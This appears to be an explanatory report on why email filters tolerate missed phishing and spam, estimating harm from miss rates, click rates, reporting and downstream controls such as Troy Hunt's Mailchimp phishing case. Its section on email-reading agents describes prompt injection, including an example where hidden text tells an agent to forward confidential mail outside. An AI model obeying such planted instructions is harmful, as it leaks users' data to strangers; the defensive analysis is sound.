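# When Filter Misses Are Tolerable: The Human Step in Spam and Phishing, and Agents That Act Without It

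## Why email systems tolerate messages that filters miss

NIST, the US standards agency, defines phishing as an attempt to acquire sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent email or website in which the attacker poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. Attackers also use phishing to obtain payments and install malicious software. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into a harmful action. Spam is the broader nuisance of unsolicited bulk email, and most of it only takes up the time the recipient needs to delete it.

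Email providers filter spam and phishing, but every filter lets through some share of malicious messages, called its miss rate. Organisations mostly accept a miss rate above zero because a missed message usually does nothing until a person clicks, pays or types in a password. That reasoning depends on a human reader, but language-model agents now read mail too, and some of them act on it without asking anyone.

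### One email, from sending to loss

In March 2025, an attacker used a phishing email to steal the blog mailing list of Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned. His account, *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, is detailed enough to show each point where the attack could have failed.

The attacker sent the email from an address belonging to a Belgian cleaning company. Such addresses usually have no bad reputation, so mail from them passes spam filters more easily, and this message reached the inbox. Hunt had recognised many similar emails before, but he was badly jet-lagged and read this one on his phone, where Outlook did not display the sender's address. The email led him to believe that he could no longer send his newsletter, and it was urgent enough to worry him without looking absurd. When he switched to a PC, the odd address was plainly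 visible, but he had already decided to log in.

The link led to mailchimp-sso.com, a domain unrelated to Mailchimp, the newsletter service Hunt used. His password manager did not fill in his password there. Hunt thinks this should have saved him, but so many legitimate services register users on one domain and log them in on another that an empty password field is not unusual. He typed in the password himself, then the one-time code that was his second login factor, and the attacker's software relayed both to the real site. A login method tied to the genuine domain, such as a passkey, would have stopped the attack here, but Mailchimp did not offer one.

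Then the page hung, and Hunt realised what he had done. He changed his password on the real site at once, but the attacker's software had already exported about 16,000 records, including the addresses of 7,535 people who had unsubscribed. Cloudflare, whose network relayed traffic to the phishing site, shut the site down two hours and fifteen minutes after Hunt had entered his details. Hunt also deleted an access key that the attacker had created, which prevented further theft from the account, but nobody could recall the exported list.

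The filter miss was necessary for this loss but far from sufficient. If Hunt had slept better, or if Mailchimp had supported passkeys, the same email would have sat harmlessly in his inbox. The case is also unrepresentative, because Hunt did not write a blog post about each similar email he spotted and ignored.

### What a filter does, and what its threshold trades away

A filter estimates how suspicious a message is and acts when the estimate passes a threshold. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists the usual evidence in *Phishing attacks*, its guidance for organisations: the sending IP address, the domain name, lists of allowed and denied senders, the attachment type and malware scans. Many filters add a machine-learning model. A filter can put a suspicious message in the junk folder, hold it in quarantine or refuse it. People can still click a bad link in a junk folder,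 but blocking every suspicious message loses some legitimate mail.

Administrators can often adjust the threshold themselves. Microsoft's *Anti-phishing policies* documentation describes four levels. At the lowest, the filter applies its most severe treatment only to messages it rates as phishing with very high confidence, while the highest level extends that treatment even to messages rated with low confidence. Microsoft warns that good messages are more likely to be marked as bad at each higher level.

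The trade-off has had an exact form since 1998, when Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, treated filtering as a decision under unequal costs. Losing a legitimate message is far worse than seeing a piece of junk, so their filter marked a message as junk only if it put the probability above 99.9%. Two years later Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, wrote out the general rule. Suppose that blocking a legitimate message costs λ times as much as letting a spam message through, and that the filter gives a message probability p of being spam. Blocking it then has an expected cost of (1 − p)λ, and delivering it has an expected cost of p. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

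p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 999 it is 0.999, the value that Sahami and colleagues used.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Turning their percentages back into approximate message counts gives this:

| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 398 | 83 | 2 |
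| 0.999 | 303 | 178 | 0 |

The version of the filter in the second row blocks two fewer legitimate messages than the version in the first, but lets through 95 more spam messages. The two versions differ in how many words they examined as well as in threshold, so the threshold does not account for the whole difference. The second version is better only if losing a legitimate message is more than about 48 times as bad as missing a spam message. At λ = 999, the two blocked messages in the first row count so heavily that having no filter would be better.

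The right λ depends on what happens to a message after the filter misclassifies it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought 999 reasonable if the filter deletes what it blocks, and 9 or even 1 if it returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address. They measured the harm of missed spam by the time needed to delete it, but the harm of missed phishing is the damage that results, averaged over all the missed phishing emails. If that average is 100 times the nuisance of deleting spam, λ drops from 999 to about 10, and the best threshold drops from 0.999 to about 0.91. Judging whether a filter's threshold is right therefore requires an estimate of what happens to the messages it misses.

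### The argument for tolerating misses

The usual case for accepting a miss rate above zero has five steps.

1. Some malicious messages get past any filter that people are willing to use.
2. Most of these messages do harm only if a person acts on them.
3. Many of the people who receive them do not act.
4. When someone does act, other safeguards stop or undo part of the harm.
5. The harm that remains is worth bearing, given what it would cost to reduce it further.

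If all five steps hold, it can be acceptable for a filter to miss some messages. An organisation can check steps 1 to 4 against its mail logs, incident records and published measurements. Step 5 is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable, so measurements cannot settle it. Step 2 includes the word "most" because some attacks need no human step.

NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) describes a campaign in which later defences contained what the filter missed. A financial company with about 4,000 staff received 1,800 emails that posed as an urgent invoice and carried malware. The company's filtering service stopped 1,750. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that arrived, but current security updates prevented 13 infections. On the remaining machine, the malware tried to contact its operator, but the company detected and blocked the connection, then cleaned the machine within a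 few hours. The NCSC chose this example to promote layered defences, so it shows that the layers can all work together but is little evidence of how often they do.

The same company's staff also reported 25 of the emails, some after clicking, and those reports were the company's first sign that anything had got past the filter. Human readers can fall for an attack, but some also warn everyone else. An organisation that no longer has people read its email loses those warnings unless it replaces them.

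Step 5 is harder than it looks, partly because the person who accepts the risk often doesn't bear the loss. Hunt's subscribers, for example, bore a loss even though they had clicked on nothing. Stricter precautions also take time, and the NCSC points out that users who examined every email in depth would have none left for work.

### The formula

The argument becomes testable once each step has a number attached:

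**Expected harm = attack messages sent × miss rate × chance the message is read × chance the reader takes the harmful action × chance nothing stops it afterwards × loss per case**

| Factor | What it counts | Measures in the NCSC guidance that lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack messages sent | Malicious messages that attackers address to the organisation in a fixed period | Few; the attacker mostly sets this number |
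| Miss rate | Share of those messages that the filter lets through | Filtering on the mail server, on by default for all users |
| Chance the message is read | Share of the missed messages that a recipient opens and reads | None; answering email is part of the job |
| Chance the reader takes the harmful action | Share of the read messages after which the reader does what the attack needs | Confirming important requests through a second channel; password managers |
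| Chance nothing stops it afterwards | Share of those actions that no downstream control blocks or reverses | Updated devices, blocked websites, a second login factor, quick incident response |
| Loss per case | Average loss when an attack runs to its end, in money or another fixed unit | Fewer accounts with privileged access |

For the malware campaign, the calculation is 1,800 × 50/1,800 × 14/50 × 1/14 = 1 infected machine. The fraction 14/50 combines reading and acting because the company could count clicks but not the people who read the email without clicking. Steps often have to be combined this way with real data, and this causes no error as long as the calculation doesn't also include a separate reading rate.

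The multiplication is valid only if each factor is measured on the messages that got past the previous step. The chance that a reader acts must therefore come from messages that got past the filter. Those are probably more convincing than the ones it caught, so a click rate measured on crude spam would make the estimate too low. The miss rate also depends on the denominator. *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source filter Apache SpamAssassin, divides missed spam by all spam, so missing 30 of 1,000 spam messages gives a rate of 3%, however much legitimate mail arrived. Dividing by all mail would lower the rate and make the filter look better.

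The result is also an average, so a thousand thefts of £100 count the same as one theft of £100,000, even though a small firm might survive the small thefts but not the large one.

### When the reader is an agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read content and take actions for a user. An email agent reads the inbox and often attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. Depending on what its user has connected, it can also reply, forward messages, follow links, fill in forms and buy things. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark of such agents, notes that they interpret outside content while they have access to private information. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In one, a person asks the model whether a message is safe and then decides. In the other, the model decides, and Litvak calls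 a missed phishing email "a completed security failure". This is true in Litvak's tests because the agent either proceeds with a link or blocks it, and the test ends there. A deployed agent may have further checks after that decision.

Agents are open to ordinary social engineering, such as a false invoice, and also to prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in outside content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for draft replies to meeting requests, and one email in the inbox contains white-on-white text telling the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The user can't see the text, but the agent processes it. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection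 (it may be worse)* that the cause is that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A model may therefore treat a stranger's order to forward confidential files as part of its task, even though a clerk reading the same order would know it came from a stranger. In practice the two kinds of attack overlap. OpenAI finds that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, though The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. *AgentPhishing* cautions that success with injected instructions does not establish how well plain deception works, so each needs its own test.

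The formula still applies when an agent does the reading, but any of its factors may change. The miss rate may rise, because existing defences look for attacks on people. Text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, whose author works on Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous websites, considers it very unlikely that such a service would even recognise a site carrying a prompt injection. An agent told to handle the whole inbox will read every message, including those a tired person would have skipped. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Some downstream controls may also disappear. Hunt's attacker had to get past a login, but an attacker who misleads an agent that is already logged in needs neither a password nor a second factor.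 The loss per case depends on how much access the user has granted. The least obvious change is in the chance that the reader takes the harmful action, since an agent could be more or less likely than a person to do what the attacker wants.

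## Measuring what filters miss and what people do with it

The number of malicious messages that reach inboxes is the number of attack messages sent multiplied by the miss rate, the first two factors of the formula. That number is hard to find. The best-known figure comes from Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025), a post denying a rumour that Google had warned all Gmail users of a major security problem. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts, which would make the miss rate less than 0.1%, but it gives no counts, time period or method.

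No email provider, including Google, can know its true miss rate. A filter misses a message by classifying it as legitimate, and the provider learns of the mistake only if something later exposes it, such as a user's report, a second scan or an investigation after a theft. Suppose a provider blocks 999,000 malicious messages in a month and later discovers that it delivered another 900. It will calculate a miss rate of 0.09%. If it also delivered 4,100 that nobody recognised, the true rate is about 0.5%, more than five times as high.

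The percentage also depends on how much crude junk attackers send. If they sent this provider another million copies of an old scam and the filter blocked them all, the true miss rate would halve to 0.25%, but the same 5,000 dangerous messages would still arrive. A count of missed messages per user is more useful for deciding whether the misses are tolerable.

### Two vendors' counts

Microsoft (2026) counts misses this way in a quarterly benchmark of Defender, its own email filter. The benchmark compares Defender with secure email gateways, other vendors' filters that check mail before it reaches the mailbox. From February to April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats per 1,000 users than the best gateway.

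Microsoft also measures what happens after delivery, because a filter can still remove a message from the inbox when new evidence turns up. Some customers run a second vendor's product alongside Defender that does the same. In their inboxes, Defender accounted for 96% of the malicious messages removed after delivery, up from 71% in the previous quarter and 45% in an earlier edition of Microsoft's benchmark. The 96% is a share of the messages removed, not of all the malicious messages that reached the inbox. If the two products together removed 100 messages and overlooked another 50, Defender would have removed 96 of the 150, but its reported share would still be 96%.

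Microsoft has also changed its definition of a miss. In the earlier edition, Microsoft did not count a threat as missed if the filter removed it shortly after delivery. Microsoft now counts every threat that a gateway failed to detect before delivery, so the two editions' counts are not comparable. The new definition fits the formula better because removing a message before anyone opens it already lowers the chance that the message is read. Excluding that message from the misses as well would count the removal twice.

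Proofpoint, which sells a competing gateway, publishes numbers that favour its own product. Across 696 customer assessments between July 2025 and April 2026, it found that Microsoft's filter missed a median of 408 advanced threats a year per 1,000 users. Microsoft did detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, but took a median of 41.7 minutes. Each vendor relies heavily on its own detectors to decide what was a threat, so it is better at identifying a competitor's misses than its own, and messages that both products miss count against neither. These benchmarks therefore cannot show which filter is better. Proofpoint's figure still gives a rough order of magnitude, about four missed messages a year for every ten users.

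### Misses that employees caught

Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied real misses at five companies. Their material was the malicious email that had passed every filter and that employees then reported. The largest company, a travel-software multinational with more than 20,000 staff, oversees email security for the other four. An average month looked roughly like this:

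| Stage | Emails per month |
| --- | --- |
| Arrived from outside | 60 million |
| Blocked as malicious or spam | 10 million |
| Delivered | 50 million |
| Reported by employees as suspicious | 14,000 |
| Confirmed by experts as malicious | 500 |

The 500 and the 10 million can't be used to calculate a meaningful share of bad mail stopped by the filters (it would be 99.995%), because the 10 million includes ordinary spam and the 500 leaves out every malicious email that nobody reported.

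A reporting rate from elsewhere allows a rough correction. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes an experiment at another large company, where employees reported 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails they received. If staff at the five companies reported real misses at the same rate, 500 reports a month would mean about 5,300 missed emails, or roughly one in every 9,000 delivered. The true number could be much lower, because the five companies strongly encourage reporting, or much higher, because emails that got past several filters may also have fooled more readers.

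With one miss in 9,000 emails, someone doing random audits would have to examine thousands of legitimate messages to find a single malicious one. It takes less work to run delivered mail through a second, stricter filter and have people check only what it flags. The company in the Zurich experiment did this with reported emails, using slower checks that follow links. This method still doesn't count messages that get past both filters.

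The number of reports is also a poor guide to trends. Boulila's five companies averaged 885 confirmed malicious emails a month from March to December 2023, and 518 a month from January to October 2024. Better filters could explain the drop, but so could fewer attacks or employees reporting less.

The 5,181 malicious emails from 2024 are more informative about what a miss looks like. Half contained no link or other web content. A typical one posed as the billing department of a partner company and pressed the recipient to reply about an overdue balance. Another 30% led to a working page with a fake login form, and in nearly three quarters of those emails, the page was a copy of one of the five companies' own login pages. The attackers typically registered the domain more than three weeks in advance, because filters distrust new domains. Most also put the fake page behind a free test that keeps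 out automated visitors, including the scanners that filters use to inspect links.

Boulila and colleagues caution that employees may be better at recognising a fake of their own company's login page, in which case such emails would be over-represented among the reports. Even so, the average miss is unlikely to be a badly spelled message from a stranger.

### Buying, clicking and submitting

How often people act on a message depends on what the sender wants them to do. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues noted that no quantitative study had measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that was sending spam, and followed some of its campaigns from the sending of each email to the checkout of an online pharmacy. According to KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008), almost 350 million emails over 26 days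 led to 28 sales, one for every 12.5 million sent.

This historical figure is about spam and does not belong in an estimate of phishing losses. Buying pills takes more effort than opening a link. The 350 million emails also include those that filters blocked, so the rate already reflects the miss rate. Multiplying it by a miss rate would count the filter's effect twice.

The usual method for phishing is simulation, in which an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records what they do. The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, and the submission rate is the share who go on to enter credentials. Three large experiments used this method with random assignment. Lain and colleagues, of ETH Zurich, worked with a company whose business includes logistics, finance and transport. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing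 Training in Practice*, studied UC San Diego Health, a hospital organisation. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied an American financial technology firm. Fortra, a security vendor with a commercial interest in phishing training, also provides totals from more than 7,500 simulated campaigns.

| Source | Recipients | Simulated emails per person | Clicked | Went on to the harmful action | Reported |
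| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | 5.67% | 4.14% | 9.4% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | About one a month for 8 months | 12.7% | Not measured | Not given |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | 10.4% | Not measured | 9.6% |
| Fortra | 14 million | Varied | 5.42% | 1.99% | 10.5% |

All percentages are shares of emails sent. The 12.7% is an average over the hospital's ten different emails, weighted by the number of recipients.

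For every 100 people who clicked, about 37 submitted a password in Fortra's data, while 73 took the harmful action in the Zurich experiment. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. Three of their eight emails carried an attachment, and for those the harmful action was enabling macros, which are small programs inside a document. The company could not see who had only opened the attachment, so the researchers set clicks on those emails equal to harmful actions, which raises the ratio. The company also never checked whether the submitted passwords were real, so some of the "victims" may have deliberately entered fake ones.

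A click rate is a weak substitute for a submission rate. Bank employees in Fortra's data clicked about as often as everyone else, at 5.21%, but only 0.37% submitted a password, less than a fifth of the overall rate. Fortra's breakdown by industry needs some care, though, because it also shows gaming employees submitting passwords twice as often as they clicked, which makes no sense if they had to click the link to reach the form.

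The Zurich average hides something that matters more for filter misses. Lain and colleagues put a warning at the top of two thirds of the simulated emails, stating that the message looked suspicious. A message that a filter has mistaken for a legitimate one usually carries no such warning, so the relevant rate is the one for the remaining third. Dividing the published counts by the roughly 39,300 emails sent to each group gives these rates:

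| Warning on the email | Clicked | Took the harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed, with reasons | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The rate of harmful actions without a warning is nearly twice the headline figure of 4.14%. The table is good evidence that warnings work, but the company put them only on its simulated emails, so employees who had fallen for a simulated email could learn that the banner indicated an exercise. Listing specific reasons for suspicion made no significant difference.

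### Does training lower the rate?

Vendors of phishing training report large effects. Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025) reports figures from KnowBe4, one of the largest vendors. A third of employees interacted with simulated phishing before training, and that rate fell by 86% afterward. The three experiments compared trained and untrained employees over the same period, and none found an effect nearly as large.

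In the Zurich experiment, half of the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for a simulated email. That half went on to take 2,730 harmful actions, compared with 2,155 in the half that never saw the page. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so it supports this explanation only tentatively. The training was also voluntary, so the result does not extend to mandatory courses.

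Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message, and found that the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. One reason the effect was so small is that many people spent little time on the material, with more than half of the visits to a training page ending within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but those who chose to complete it may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital also required an annual general security course, but how recently an employee had taken it made no detectable difference.

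At the financial technology firm, training was mandatory and came before the simulation. Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of the emails and untrained employees on 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rozema and Davis conclude that training is ineffective, which is a little stronger than their data allow. The control group had only 462 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points fewer clicks with training to about 3.5 points more. That range includes a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. Trained employees also did somewhat better relative to untrained employees on the hardest emails than on the easy ones. The experiment does rule out a reduction anywhere near 86%.

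Such a discrepancy most likely comes from differences in how difficult the emails were. At the hospital, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would record a 94% fall in its click rate even if nobody had learned anything. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that KnowBe4's customers switched to easier emails, though the hospital's figures don't show that they did.

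Rozema and Davis measured difficulty more systematically with the NIST Phish Scale, which rates an email on how many visible clues it has, such as spelling mistakes or an odd address, and on how well its story fits the recipient's work. Security staff at the firm sorted 19 emails into three levels. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones, which had few clues and a plausible story.

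### Choosing a rate for messages that got through

Simulations differ from attacks in ways that can raise or lower the estimate. The hospital's IT staff told its filter to let the simulated emails through, so the filter had not screened out the easily detected ones. Employers also avoid some stories that criminals use. The financial technology firm excluded family emergencies, and the company in Zurich's study cancelled a simulated request from its chief executive because it caused confusion. But simulated emails often use inside knowledge that a stranger might lack, such as a real vacation policy. Employees who know that exercises happen may be warier than usual, or may click more carelessly because they expect no harm.

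Automated clicks are a simpler source of error in phishing simulations. Security software often opens links to inspect them, and the simulation platform may record each visit as an employee's click. Ho and colleagues found such visits in two of the early months of their study and discarded clicks that came from Microsoft's network. Rozema and Davis could not exclude them entirely. An employer that sees many clicks within a second or two of delivery should check where they came from before blaming its staff.

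The largest gap is that simulations mostly test links and attachments, while half of the misses that Boulila and colleagues examined had no link. Those messages do harm when the recipient replies and eventually pays, which the click rates above don't measure. An organisation that pays many invoices needs a separate estimate for this kind of fraud, perhaps from a simulation that counts replies or from its own record of attempted payments.

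Medians cause a different problem. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), probably the most widely quoted source on the subject, gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated email campaigns, as quoted in Ucar's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Ucar runs Keepnet, which contributed data to Verizon's report. The median for simulations by voice call or text message is closer to 2%, but it is based on only 35 campaigns.

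A median click rate of 1.4% means that half of the campaigns had higher rates, but it doesn't measure how much higher. Expected harm depends on the total number of clicks, and a few effective emails can produce most of them. At the hospital, the vacation email made up 12% of the emails sent and 29% of the clicks. If a company ran nine campaigns with a click rate of 1.4% and one with 30%, its median would be 1.4% and its average 4.3%. Using the median in the formula would underestimate the harm by a factor of three.

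The best available evidence on emails that get past a good filter is how people behave when they receive a plausible email without a warning. It suggests a click rate of 10% to 15%, based on the unwarned group in Zurich's study and the hard emails at the financial technology firm, and about 30% for an unusually effective story. Harmful actions are rarer, at 7.6% in the unwarned group. Fortra's 2% is a reasonable lower figure because it averages over emails of every kind. All these rates are shares of emails delivered, so the formula needs no separate factor for whether people read the email.

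### From one message to a year

Even when few people click on any one phishing email, the share who have clicked at least once grows as more emails arrive. In the Zurich experiment, the average click rate was below 6%, but 32% of participants had clicked at least once after eight simulated emails. At the hospital, just under 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked by the eighth. An organisation therefore cannot identify its careful employees once and rely on them to stay careful.

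For a whole organisation the relevant number is larger still, because a single success may be enough for the attacker. If an organisation receives n missed messages a year and each leads to the harmful action with probability p, it should expect n × p harmful actions. If the messages are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Proofpoint's rough figure of 0.4 missed messages per user per year, a firm with 50 employees receives 20 of them a year, and a firm with 1,000 receives 400. The table uses three values of p. The lowest, 0.5%, combines Verizon's median click rate with Fortra's ratio of submissions to clicks. The middle value is Fortra's submission rate, and the highest comes from the unwarned group in the Zurich experiment.

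| Chance of harmful action per missed message | 50 employees: expected actions | 50 employees: chance of at least one | 1,000 employees: expected actions | 1,000 employees: chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% | 2 | 87% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 7.6% | 1.5 | 79% | 30 | Over 99.9% |

Even on the most favourable assumption, the larger firm will probably see at least one harmful action within a year. Even if only one recipient in 200 falls for a phishing message, it can be almost certain that someone at the firm will fall for one that year.

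The formula's assumption that clicks are independent is not quite right. With a 5.67% click rate and eight emails, it predicts that 37% of participants click at least once, while the Zurich experiment found 32%. Some people clicked several times, and many of those who saw warnings never clicked. Real attacks are also clustered, since copies of one convincing email may reach 30 people on the same morning. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one harmful action but does not change the expected number of harmful actions.

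The expected number of harmful actions is also a better guide to a decision than the chance of at least one. Suppose the larger firm buys a filter that halves its misses from 400 to 200. At a 2% rate, the expected number of harmful actions falls from eight to four. Not all of these actions end in a loss, but the reduction may still be well worth paying for. The chance of at least one falls only from over 99.9% to about 98%, so by that measure the same purchase would look pointless.

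### Reports that protect other people

An employee's report can protect colleagues who haven't opened the same email yet. Three sources give a reporting rate, all between 9.4% and 10.5%. At that rate, an email sent to a hundred people would get about ten reports, which is plenty, and the first provides most of the protection. Fortra still calls the rate disappointing, because nine in ten simulated attacks go unreported.

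The speed of reporting then matters. In the Zurich experiment, about 10% of the reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues apply this to a company in which 100 employees receive the same phishing email. They expect 8 to 25 reports, depending on the kind of staff, and a first report within five minutes "with high probability". That is right for the upper end, since with 25 reports and a tenth of them in the first five minutes, the chance of at least one by then is about 92%. With 8 reports, it is only about 55%.

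People who click are often faster than people who report. According to KnowBe4, an earlier Verizon report put the median time to click on a phishing link at 21 seconds, with another 28 seconds to enter data. A report can still help colleagues who haven't opened the email yet, provided that someone acts on it. At the financial technology firm, the median report came 21 minutes after the email. Rozema and Davis found that, of the 17 emails that were both reported and clicked, nine were reported first, typically about half an hour before the first click. An organisation that reviews reports once a day would waste that lead, so Rozema and Davis recommend an automated response.

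Both experiments spread their emails out over weeks or months, so neither observed a real mass mailing, where every copy arrives at once. In the last five months of the Zurich study, however, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced these to 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, about 31 for every report. They calculate that the reports would have exposed each campaign soon after it began, but this is a reconstruction, and the company did not stop the campaigns that way.

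Reports take time to check, and many are wrong. About two thirds of the reports in the Zurich experiment were accurate, or nearly four fifths if reporting spam counts as correct. An automated system sorted the reports first and left the IT department with about 1.5 emails a day, for a reporting population of 21,000. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught something reported more afterwards.

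It is less clear whether training increases reporting. DomainTools (2025) quotes an earlier Verizon report in which about 21% of recently trained employees reported simulated phishing, compared with a base rate of 5%. Rozema and Davis assigned training at random and found reporting rates of 9.7% among trained employees and 8.9% among untrained ones, not a significant difference. The randomised result deserves more weight, despite its small control group, because employers that train often may also have a better reporting button or staff who are keener to use it.

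A warning is useful only if other people have received the same attack. The phishing sites that Boulila and colleagues traced had a median of one reported email each, which suggests that many of these attacks had very few targets. Small organisations also have fewer people to report an attack, and in Fortra's data those with under 250 employees reported only 2.5% of simulated emails. If a small firm's bookkeeper is the only person to receive a false invoice, the bookkeeper has to recognise it without a warning from anyone else.

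## Counting what is stopped after a person has acted

An attack can still fail after the bookkeeper pays the false invoice or a colleague types a password into a fake login page. The fifth factor of the formula is the chance that no downstream control stops or undoes the harm. These controls can include a browser warning, a second login factor, a check for unusual logins, the removal of the phishing site and a bank's hold on the payment. Some work immediately, while others depend on how soon somebody notices the attack.

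### A year of visits to phishing pages

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed phishing attacks on one large financial company's customers from October 2018 to September 2019. The figures are old, but few studies trace attacks from the first visit to the fraud.

Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the website they imitate, and some then send the victim to that site. Each request leaves a record in the real company's logs. The researchers matched these records to lists of known phishing addresses and filtered out automated visitors. Cookies from earlier visits to the real site linked some of the remaining visitors to customer accounts, so the company could check whether fraud followed.

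The logs contained 4.8 million records of visits by identifiable customers. The paper's abstract calls these 4.8 million victims, but the average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was probably smaller. An average attack went like this, with times counted from the moment its address appeared in a phishing feed:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 h 42 min before | First visit, probably the attacker testing the page |
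| 8 h 44 min before | First victim arrives |
| Detection | Just over 62% of the victims have already visited |
| 2 h after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's success to 44% of its earlier level |
| 7 h after | Warnings reach roughly their full effect |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim arrives |

Of the identifiable customers who visited a phishing page, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account. Oest and colleagues consider this a lower bound, partly because they could not see what criminals did with stolen data elsewhere. The company was also securing visitors' accounts during the last three months, which probably prevented some fraud. But criminals might have defrauded some of these customers anyway.

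The study did not record how many visitors submitted a password, but Fortra's data and the Zurich experiment, with 37 and 73 harmful actions per 100 clicks, allow a rough estimate. If the company's customers behaved similarly, between 10% and 20% of their submissions ended in fraud. That range is a usable first estimate of the chance that nothing stops the attack after someone submits a password. It probably overstates how well the controls work, because it counts every stolen password that an attacker never used as an attack the controls stopped.

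The study's most quoted finding is that a small collection of campaigns, the largest 10% of attacks when grouped by domain, accounted for 89.13% of victims. The top twenty campaigns accounted for only 23.57%, so the collection includes many more than twenty. One of the twenty ran for 259 days on a hijacked website, and another drew nearly 50,000 visits in a single day. When the researchers reported such sites, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server before the blocklists reacted.

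This concentration affects how to score a control. If victims are distributed as in the study, a control that stops the smallest 90% of attacks protects only about 11% of victims.

### Browser warnings

Browsers check the addresses people visit against a blocklist and show a warning if they find a match. The victim doesn't have to notice anything, but the warning comes too late for anyone who visited before the address was on the list. The check also does nothing against an email that asks for a reply or a payment and contains no link. Half of Boulila's misses were emails of this kind.

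A newer study, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed only 18.4% of them. Listing took 4.5 days on average, and by then 84% of the sites were already offline.

The seven-hour and 4.5-day figures measure different things, so they don't show that warnings have slowed since 2019. Lee and colleagues measured when addresses appeared on a list, across 1,654 imitated brands. Oest and colleagues measured how quickly phishing stopped working on people with protected browsers, for a single brand, which Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal. Lee and colleagues also object that most phishing pages don't load files from the company they imitate, so the older study may have covered an unusual selection of pages.

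A test from October 2026 suggests that blocklist coverage is still poor. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, ran an automated investigator on a live stream of web addresses for four weeks and found 4,042 new scam sites. At least 71% of them were on none of four popular blocklists. Google's list covered 16.3% at first and 33.0% within seven days of the researchers' reports. It covered 44.1% of sites that steal passwords but only 7.9% of other scams, such as fake shops and investment platforms that take money through what looks like an ordinary purchase.

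### Controls at the login

A second login factor stops an attacker who has only the password. It works immediately, even if nobody notices the theft, but it fails against a site that relays one-time codes, as in Hunt's case. Two of the large attacks that Oest and colleagues examined went further, showing victims the real site's pages live while recording everything they entered. Oest and colleagues suggest security keys against such relays because, like passkeys, they work only on the genuine domain.

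A service can also compare each login with the customer's usual device and location, then block it or ask for more proof if it looks unusual. This can catch an attacker who has the right password, but not one whose login resembles the customer's own. Slower checks are also useful because fraud may not follow immediately. In the PayPal data, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the victim visited a phishing page, although the earliest came within an hour. The company used that interval to flag the accounts of customers it had seen on phishing pages, without waiting for them to notice the fraud.

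None of these controls affects a false invoice, because the attacker never logs in.

### Takedown

Removing a phishing site protects people who have not yet visited it, but not those who have already entered a password. Removal usually starts with a report. In the PayPal study, the first report from a recipient came an average of 9.62 hours after a campaign's first email, much later than in the workplace experiments.

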